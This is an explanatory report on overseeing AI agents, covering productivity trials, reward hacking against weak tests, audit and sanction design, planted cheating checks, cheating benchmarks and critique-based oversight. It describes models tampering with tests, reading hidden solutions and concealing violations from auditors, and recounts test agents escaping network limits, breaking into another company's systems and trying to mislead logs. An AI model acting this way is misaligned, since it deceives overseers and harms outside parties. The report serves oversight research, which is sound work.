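A count of merged code is similarly open to dispute. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which the count does not measure. He presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

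Later changes to code provide some evidence about its quality. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found that in open-source projects, more of the code written by agents was later rewritten or deleted than of the code written by people. This could mean that the agents' code was worse, or that people use agents more on projects that change quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverted changes did not become more frequent as output doubled. Problems that appear after code is in use are generally hard to trace to a cause. If the database loses records in its fourth month, the cause might be the agent's code, a later change by someone else or a faulty disk.

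Developers also cannot wait months for every result during training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulation of the consequences. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates advice by how well she expects it to turn out, and the advice itself can raise her expectations. If a shopping assistant says that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer may rate the answer highly. With hindsight feedback, a model first simulates the customer buying the television and finding that the feature is missing, and the evaluator rates the answer only after seeing this.

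Liang and colleagues tried the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and report that it served users better than ordinary RLHF. They also argue that it can work when the AI system being trained simulates the consequences itself, because the rating no longer depends on a forecast that the advice has influenced. But a simulation includes only consequences that the simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no record that the television lacks the feature, the simulated customer may be satisfied. Hindsight feedback therefore suits advice whose consequences are easy to predict once the facts are known, but would help less with an unforeseen fault in a database.

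### Randomised trials

A randomised trial addresses the attribution problem by randomly choosing which tasks the AI system helps with. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, so an overseer who relied on their impressions would have reached the wrong conclusion.

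Trials like this cost a lot for the precision they give. METR paid $150 an hour, so 246 tasks of one to two hours each would cost about $37,000 to $74,000 in pay alone. The interval was still 37 points wide, and halving that would take about four times as many tasks. Developers may also have moved on to better tools by the time a trial ends.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its latest update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

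The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. AI probably helped most on these tasks. For example, if AI would have cut the time by 60% on the one task in five that developers held back, and cut it by 4% on the rest, the trial would show a 4% reduction when the true average was about 15%. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but cannot say by how much.

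The lower pay of $50 an hour and the way people now use agents caused other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made the time per task hard to record. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it might discourage more people from taking part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

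Asking people is easier, but their answers are hard to interpret. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR suggests that its staff may have been thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

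### When a better check becomes the reward

An overseer who finds a better check may want to train on it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports training on four kinds of check, each for a different kind of programming work.

| Check | Work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, plus a monitor of the agent's actions | Fixing bugs | Passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
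| A judge that sees the page in use | Web pages | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies to the agent | Everyday software work | Score on SWE-bench Verified was 59.8%, against 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| An agent that inspects and tests the program | Whole programs | Score was 23.5, against 21.6 with the same amount of randomly chosen data |

When a model was trained to write web pages, a judge that graded them from only their source code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code. The judge that replaced it opens each page in a browser, clicks and types according to a plan, and grades what happens. Code length stayed stable under this judge, presumably because extra code doesn't raise the score unless the page works better.

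The user feedback came from software engineers at the company, and a language model classified their replies. After the opening request, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because people usually moved on to the next request when the work was right. The replies come from the people who wanted the work done, but they can object only to faults they have noticed.

The agent that graded whole programs also needed checking, because it sometimes repaired a program before grading it or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. The agent's filtering also mattered less than the amount of data, since training on about twice as many unfiltered examples gave a higher score (24.8) than training on the filtered set.

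The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy gets stronger, so developers must keep improving the verifier too. The bug-fixing results give this some support. Without the monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training, but a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. With the monitor, which the team updated throughout training, such passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. But the team counts a pass as clean if the monitor does not flag it, so a policy that learned to evade the monitor would also look clean. The team also compared training with the monitor only to training without it, so the experiment does not show whether a monitor that nobody updated would have failed.

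A faulty reward may also do little harm, at least for a while. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small language model on 250 short Python exercises from a public set whose tests accept some wrong programs. One group of training runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, while the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise. The two groups were otherwise the same, and Zhang chose the main analyses in advance.

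The original tests overstated the model's success during training by 8.4 points. On new exercises, however, models trained on the fuller tests did only 0.2 points better than models trained on the original ones. The upper limit for that difference was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided beforehand to treat anything up to 1.5 points as negligible. The new exercises were graded with the fuller tests, which should have favoured the models trained on those tests, so the near-tie is fairly convincing. Two other small models gave similar results.

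Zhang confirmed that 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the fuller tests were wrong. Some of the others may have failed because the fuller tests were faulty. The same wrong programs already appeared in samples from the untrained model, and their share did not grow, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests. This explanation comes from analyses that Zhang did not plan in advance.

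Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained each for 400 steps. The exercises gave them little to exploit, while the Qwen Team's stronger agents could search project histories and the web. Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 solutions per exercise and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the fuller ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward the models later earned on each exercise. An overseer can use this small check to find the tests that most need repair before training begins.

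### Worn-out tests and rare harms

A hidden test loses value each time its result influences which version the overseer keeps, even if the agent never sees the test. Suppose 20 versions of a program would each pass half of all possible hidden tests. On a suite of 93 tests, chance alone moves each version's pass rate by about 5 points, so if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 60%, and the overseer will see a 10-point improvement that isn't real. If the developers then revise the agent to raise this score, the hidden suite will work no better than a visible one.

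To avoid this, the overseer can divide the hidden tests into two sets, using one to choose between versions and the other only to grade the final choice. If she rejects that version and asks for another, she needs new tests for the next final grade. She should also withhold detailed results from the developers where she can, since they can learn much more from a list of failed tests than from a single pass rate.

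Rare harms are hard to detect with any of the four checks. If 200 programs run without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, using the standard approximation that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that fewer than one program in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 programs without a failure, and these would have to resemble the programs people will use later. The owner should not wait for such a sample when a fault would destroy her records. An engineer can try to cause the failure deliberately, for example by cutting the power while the database is writing, and then check which records survive.

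## Deciding how often to audit and what a violation should cost

An overseer who can't examine every run closely has to decide how many to audit. An audit is an in-depth check of a finished run, including how the agent got its result. The right number depends on whether the overseer wants to measure how often something goes wrong or to discourage the agent from breaking rules, such as a ban on tampering with its tests.

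### Finding a fault and deterring a violation

The number of audits she needs to find a fault doesn't depend on how many runs there are. If 1% of runs have the fault, n random audits all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, whether the company has 10,000 runs or ten million. This assumes that the auditors always recognise the fault when it is there. If they recognise it only half the time, she needs 598 audits. She can measure how often they recognise it by mixing some programs with known faults into their work without telling them which ones.

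To deter violations, she has to audit a certain share of the runs. An agent that weighs gains against losses has no reason to break a rule if

audit probability × detection probability × sanction ≥ gain from violating

The detection probability is the chance that an audit recognises a violation after the agent has done what it can to hide it. The sanction and the gain are both in units of the agent's reward. With a gain of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 and a sanction of 20, auditing 10% of runs is just enough, because the expected loss (0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1) equals the gain. With a sanction of 1, even auditing every run is not enough, because the expected loss is only 0.5. This is the case when an agent caught by an audit loses only its credit for the task, because the sanction then equals the gain.

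An audit programme can therefore reveal a fault without deterring violations. With the same detection probability of 0.5, auditing 598 of 10,000 runs would probably reveal a fault present in 1% of them. But because the audits cover only 6% of the runs, they would deter a violation with a gain of 1 only if the sanction were about 33 or more.

### Why stronger auditing can produce better hiding

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a large enough penalty lets the authorities inspect rarely. People's limited wealth restricts how large a penalty can be. The developer of an AI agent writes the training objective and can in principle set any penalty, but still has to rely on evidence that the agent may be able to alter. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses both whether to violate a rule and how much effort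 to put into hiding the violation.

For example, suppose a violation is worth 1 to the agent and the sanction is also 1. An audit recognises an open violation 90% of the time. The agent can spend 0.25 on hiding the violation, which reduces the chance that an audit recognises it to 20%.

| Share of runs audited | Agent's payoff if it violates openly | Agent's payoff if it hides the violation | Chance of being caught |
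|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 27% |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 20% |

Doubling the share of runs audited from 30% to 60% makes it worthwhile for the agent to hide violations, which cuts the chance of catching it by more than half. The hiding can also mislead the overseer. If 5% of runs contain a violation both before and after the increase, she finds violations in 4.5% of the runs she audits before it and in only 1% after, so she might conclude that the agent had become more honest. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing leads agents that still commit violations to hide more, and that their chance of getting caught can fall. The harm these agents do to other people can also rise.

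A larger sanction solves the problem in this example. The audit probability times the sanction must be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to deter an open violation, and at least 0.75/0.2, or 3.75, to deter a hidden one. With a sanction of 37.5, auditing 10% of runs deters both. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives hiding, the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited, and the developer can make the sanction as large as necessary.

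If the agent can erase the evidence completely, the first condition fails. Suppose a violation gains the agent 1 and erasing the evidence reduces that gain by 0.25. The agent then keeps 0.75 whatever the audit rate and the sanction, because audits find nothing. The overseer has to protect the evidence, make it harder to erase or reduce the gain from violating. An AI agent may also give up little to hide a violation, since it can use the developer's computing resources.

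Rewarding the agent for stopping when it cannot do the task by permitted means can reduce the gain from a violation. If stopping and saying so earns 0.8, an agent that would keep 0.75 after an undetectable violation does better to stop. This matters most for tasks with no permitted solution, because if stopping earns nothing and an agent that is caught loses only the task's credit, an attempt that takes no effort is never worse than stopping. But a credit of 0.8 also makes stopping the better choice for an agent with a 70% chance of earning 1 through honest work.

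The agent may also find out before it acts whether the overseer will audit the run. Suppose finding out reduces its payoff by 0.2 and a violation gains it 1. If it violates only in runs that the overseer won't audit, its expected payoff per run is (1 − audit probability) × 1 − 0.2. The sanction doesn't affect this payoff, which stays positive until the overseer audits 80% of runs. The agent therefore has the most reason to find out in advance when audits are rare and penalties are severe. The overseer can prevent this by choosing which runs to audit only after the agent has finished.

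### Agents that expected a check

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills got past their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Gans and Holden analyse the incident using OpenAI's report and an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

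The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answers they found there. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means but kept attacking other systems. The published description of the test had led them to expect a check on how they got their answers, and they looked for ways to defeat it. The METR and Redwood investigation found that agents sought access to other systems largely to learn how the scorer worked, and that some tried to make the record of their actions misleading. OpenAI's grader ran no such check and gave credit only for a correct answer.

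Gans and Holden argue that the scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, so they would lose at most the credit for the task. Those that thought they had already been disqualified had nothing more to lose. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, so the failures were that the sanction was too small and that the grader was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. This explanation fits the reports, but Gans and Holden developed it after a single incident, and it doesn't show that a larger sanction would have prevented the attack.

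*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which also models the incident, points out that a more credible check gives agents more reason to tamper with the evidence if they can reach it, but it does not conclude that overseers should stop auditing. An overseer who doesn't know whether agents cheated on a test has learned little from it, even if one might prefer agents that cheat to agents that attack another company.

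### Do trained models respond to sanctions?

The theory assumes that an agent knows the chance of an audit and chooses the action with the best expected payoff. A model in training usually has no information about the audit rate or the sanction. Training adjusts its behavior using only the rewards it receives, so the details of the training method matter.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits while training two small models. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own version of the function that runs the tests. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were cheats. The reward was 3.5 for a passing answer, 0.5 for an ordinary failure and −2.5 for a cheat that an audit caught. The auditors ran the real tests on about a third of the passing answers.

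These random audits did not stop the cheating. In the last ten of 40 training steps, 36% to 56% of answers were cheats, compared with 53% without audits. The deterrence condition predicts this result. A cheat gains 3 over an ordinary failure and loses 6 if an audit catches it, so audits would have to cover at least half of the passing answers to deter cheating.

Li and colleagues then kept the same penalty and budget rule but changed which answers they audited, and cheating fell to almost zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Their training method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and makes answers with a positive result more likely. A cheat's result is 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass but 0.56 if 12 answers pass, so the targeted audits started with the problems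 on which the fewest answers had passed. Targeting also required about half as many audits in total as random selection, because the budget was a share of passing answers and shrank as cheating disappeared.

A larger penalty was less effective than the theory suggests. In four runs, Li and colleagues audited 40% of passing answers and gave those caught cheating a score of −11.5. The expected loss from cheating was 0.4 × 15 = 6, twice the gain. Cheating persisted in the two runs that audited all the passing answers to a problem together. In the two that audited answers one at a time, cheating stopped in one and rose to 13.7% in the other.

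Dividing by the standard deviation helps to explain this. If every passing answer to a problem is a cheat and the auditors check them all, giving the cheats any reward below that of an ordinary failure reverses the effect of the training step, but a bigger penalty does not make the reversal stronger. If auditors instead choose whole groups of answers at random, they have to check more than half of such groups to discourage cheating, however large the penalty.

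These results come from two environments and short training runs, and they depend on an audit that reliably detects cheating. Li and colleagues warn that an audit that misses some kinds of cheating would push the model towards them. Targeted audits are unsuitable for estimating how common a fault is across all runs, so the overseer still needs a random sample.

After training ends, an audit can penalize the model only if the developers use the result in further training. An overseer can still tell the agent that someone will check its work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested such a notice on five models with 20 small programming tasks. In each task, one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the tests. Some prompts included a notice that a human auditor would review every file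 change.

The notice reduced the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the 95% interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase, and the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses. Results also differed widely between models. Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the notice. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without it and 75% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 fell from 95% to 43%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These comparisons between models were exploratory. The notice did not mention any sanction.

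A different instruction worked much better. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs when the prompt stated that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. This instruction resembles giving credit for stopping, but it also told the agents what to do, so the experiment doesn't show which part made the difference. The result also suggests that some of the earlier cheating came from unclear priorities, since the original prompt instructed the agents to follow the specification but stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

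### Planted checks

An overseer can audit every run for some kinds of violation with little effort by planting an opportunity to commit one and automatically recording whether the agent takes it. For instance, she might leave an answer key in a folder the agent has no need to open and have the computer log any access, so that nobody has to read through the run and judge whether the agent cheated.

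In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built such checks into TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They gave the models a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code or an opponent's private instructions. They tested 12 models and counted a series of three games as hacked if the model used a planted opportunity in any of them. On average, models hacked 17% of series, ranging from 4% when they could edit the opponent's instructions to 35% when they could exploit a bug. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of series, so its result on one kind of check was a poor guide to its result on the other.

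Models generally cheated more as the games became harder. In longer series of the word game Wordle, they often played several games before they first used the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again. A short test on easy tasks could therefore miss cheating that appears when an agent works longer on harder ones.

The same method works for more realistic tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), the opportunity to cheat was a folder containing the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 programming and system tasks. A program recorded every time an agent read or changed these files. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of tasks with no warning in the prompt, 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, 5.7% with a mention of a possible information leak, and none with a ban on opening solutions and tests. Gemini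 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the general instruction, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and banned reading it.

The general warning is the most realistic comparison, because an overseer can forbid a specific shortcut only if she knows about it. The rate without any warning is harder to interpret, because the note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The log correctly records that the agent opened the file, but the overseer still has to decide whether this broke a rule.

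Planted checks also catch only the shortcuts that the overseer planted, so the rate they give is a lower limit on cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, instead has a language model read the whole record of each run and flag any cheating. The model can find unexpected methods, but it misses some cases, so its rates are also lower limits. Planted checks can help measure how many cases it misses, at least for the kinds of cheating that the overseer knows how to plant.

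If developers train an agent on the results of planted checks, it may learn to recognise the checks or avoid detection, just as hidden tests lose their value once developers use them to guide development. Mixing checks into real work makes them harder to recognise. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, argues that an agent that cannot tell tests from real tasks may sometimes reveal bad intentions in a test, and may behave better in real tasks. The better behaviour again depends on the agent responding to incentives as the theory assumes.

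### Why two trackers disagree

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses planted opportunities to cheat, in a public comparison of current models. It tested agents in ten categories of work. In one task, an agent has to use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken, but the image file also contains a clue to where the answer is stored. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the answer. Depending on the task, a language model or an automatic classifier decides whether the agent tried to cheat. The overall rate averages the results from all ten categories, including one that measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards a user's views.

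The security company Gray Swan also publishes rates of reward hacking in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports results from 25 test scenarios. Three of the models it names also appear in CheatBench. Others have similar names but are different versions, such as GPT-6 Astra in CheatBench and GPT-6.2 Astra in the tracker, so their rates are not comparable.

| Model | CheatBench | CheatBench without mathematics | Gray Swan |
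|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 6% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 73% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 76% | 50.9% |

Both trackers give Claude Opus 5.5 a much lower rate than the other two models, but they rank those two in opposite orders. Each rate depends on which opportunities to cheat the test includes. In CheatBench's mathematics runs, the agent could open a supposed proof of a problem it was meant to solve alone. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of these runs and in none of its runs in five other categories. Leaving out mathematics would halve its overall rate. The Gray Swan tracker weights 25 scenarios equally, so one scenario in which a model always cheats would add 4 percentage points to its rate.

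The software that connects a model to its tools, known as a harness, can matter even more. Phan and colleagues tested six models in their makers' harnesses and in a general one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in Meta's harness and 97% in the general one, while the average for GPT-6 Astra barely changed. The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat. In a chess task, replacing a sentence about beating the best chess programs with one about showing ability against other players sharply reduced cheating.

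The two trackers may also count different things. CheatBench counts unsuccessful attempts and violations of expectations that the prompt only implies. Fakti.bg does not explain Gray Swan's counting rules or identify its harness, so the published rates do not show how much each of these differences contributes.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model failed to find the opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and acted less often on those they discovered. An agent that finds 20% of the clues and uses half of those has the same 10% cheating rate as one that finds them all and uses 10%. If both found the same number of clues, the first would cheat five times as often.

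An overseer choosing a model for the database would therefore learn more by planting opportunities to cheat in her own project and testing the agent with the same harness, instructions and permissions it will have in use. She should record separately how often the agent finds these opportunities and how often it takes the ones it finds. She also has to include difficult tasks, since an easy task gives the agent little reason to cheat, and allow the agent to report that it cannot finish.

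## Splitting a judgement into smaller ones: critique and recursive oversight

Sometimes an overseer has to judge work long before its outcome is known, and no test or expert can judge all of it for her. Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page report comparing two designs for a city's tram network and recommending one. The city has to choose this year, but it won't know how well the chosen design works for about ten years. The city's transport director knows too little about demand forecasting, construction costs and public finance to judge the whole report, and so does everyone she could ask. She needs to reach a verdict through smaller judgements that she can get right.

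### Three procedures for one report

In the simplest procedure, a second model writes a *critique*, a list of specific faults, each tied to a passage. One listed fault might be that the forecast on page 84 counts passengers twice if they change trams. The director reads page 84 and decides whether the fault is real. After checking every listed fault, she gives her own verdict on the report. This works if checking a stated fault is easier than finding it, but she may still miss faults that aren't in the critique.

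*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model to help her. To judge which design is better, for example, she breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong. Copies of the model answer these, and she combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer when asked the original question directly.

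At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the director can work out alone. Once it can answer simple questions, she can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, and it then learns to answer those too. She can split the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and keep splitting until each question depends on only a few pages, so she never has to read the whole report. To save her time, another model learns how she splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. The way she combines the parts, including how much weight she gives to cost, defines a good answer, since no outside measure does.

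*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which each trained system helps a person rate the next. The director first trains an assistant on a task she can judge herself, such as checking whether a cited source supports a sentence. That assistant helps her rate a second one that reviews whole chapters, and the chapter reviewer helps her rate a final system that writes complete reports. At each stage, she trains the system on her ratings with RLHF.

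Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation. A system trained this way might write better reports than the director and her assistants could, but it might also exploit errors in their ratings. They therefore warn that the assistants must cover every aspect of the task. If no assistant checks the estimate of disruption to local shops, training may push that estimate in any direction. They suggest, among other things, having one model propose a list of aspects to check and another point out what is missing. Iterated amplification that uses imitation is less demanding, because the subanswers only have to improve somewhat on what the model could do alone. But Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications to use a learned reward too, and the same warning would apply to those.

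Recursive reward modelling also assumes that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick. They note that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no answers, unless the answer comes with an explanation. A bare recommendation to build the first design would have the same problem, so the director needs the report's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

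### Do critiques help people find faults?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries that each covered one topic from a longer text. Some reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, and they listed about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. To check that reviewers were not just accepting false claims from the model, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Reviewers found this flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted reviewers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted reviewers, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest.

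Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The director therefore can't assume a chapter is sound just because the critic identifies no faults. She could separately ask the model how likely the chapter is to contain a fault, and look more closely if the probability is high.

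Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF. Knowing about the inserted bug helped the contractors tell good critiques from ones that only sounded good.

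CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But a person had already noticed these bugs, so the result is weak evidence about bugs that people usually miss.

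CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

In another test, the critic examined ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic helped find bad answers, but the comparison probably overstates how much a critique improves the review of a typical answer. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may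 have swayed some reviewers.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer critics are probably better at finding faults. The models also judged work much shorter than the tram report, and the CriticGPT study did not test bugs spread over many lines. The director can test a current critic by inserting 20 errors into an older report of similar length, counting how many the critic finds, and having someone check a sample of the other errors it reports.

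### Critiques of critiques

If the report's arguments are too difficult for her, the director might read two critiques of it and judge which is right. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging becomes easier at each further level of critique. Their 32 participants, all graduates, worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others read two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read two critiques as well as the original answers.

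People at the higher levels build on other people's work, so a fair comparison gives the lower levels the same total effort. A critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers, so the table compares it with majority votes that use the same effort.

| Correct answers | One person | Vote on answers | Vote on critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
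| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques did better than a vote on answers in all five sets, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It did better than a vote on ordinary critiques by at most 4 points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a second level of critique to several independent critiques.

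The same participants also judged work by AI models on questions that were too hard for most of the participants. On difficult mathematics, they answered 44% of questions correctly alone and 69% after reading two solutions by the larger of two models. Reading the model's critiques raised this to 70%, but adding a third level lowered it to 66%. With the smaller model, accuracy also fell slightly at the third level, in both mathematics and English. These falls could be due to chance, but they don't support adding a third level. The researchers found that when models did all the judging, the models had notable difficulty with the higher levels.

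### Overseers with known flaws

An experiment with a simplified version of the word game Codenames shows more precisely which of an overseer's weaknesses a critic can make up for. A language model, Llama 2 7B, received six good words and four bad ones and had to give a clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed. A second program, the overseer, could only check which of two words was more similar to the clue, and the researchers deliberately gave it flaws.

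They compared three training procedures. In the basic one, the overseer worked out the score itself by comparing the words. In *consultancy*, the model also listed the words it was aiming for, and the overseer decided whether the guesser would pick them all. In the critique procedure, a second model named bad words that it claimed the guesser would pick before one of the targets. The overseer only had to decide whether any of these claims was right.

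To make the test harder, the researchers rewarded the model for fooling the overseer:

reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − score from a flawless overseer)

A higher α increases the reward for clues that look better than they are. In the basic procedure, with an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, an α of 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's score by only about 0.05. In consultancy, the true score fell by about 0.3 only once the overseer ignored two bad words and α reached 0.75.

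The critique procedure held up best against this flaw because the critic searched the bad words instead of the overseer. This follows from the design of the programs, so it is not evidence about human judges. The more informative result is that a model could still learn to play well under critique. With a flawless overseer, it reached a true score of about 2.95, compared with 3.1 in consultancy and 3.3 in the basic procedure. The overseer made about 2 comparisons per clue, compared with 9 in the basic procedure, but training required more computation.

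Neither consultancy nor critiques helped when the overseer's comparisons were biased. Similarly, a critic could help a transport director who has no time to search 200 pages for faults, but it would help less if she tends to believe optimistic forecasts, because she might reject a valid criticism of one.

### Building a verdict from parts

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling depend more on splitting judgements, because later judgements use the results of earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems, with a program in place of the person. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 63 times. The program split a question about 40 repetitions into two successive questions about 20 repetitions each.

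The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because each answer depended on several others. The experiment shows that the training can work when questions are split correctly, but not that people can split real questions well.

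In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the task of summarising a novel into smaller ones. They cut each book into about 200 pieces. A model based on GPT-3 summarised the pieces, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained, usually after three more rounds. People trained the model by writing summaries of single passages and comparing the model's attempts. They didn't have to read the whole book. If they had, each item of training data would have been over 50 times as expensive.

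For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%, but its average was well below that of the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than summaries of individual parts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

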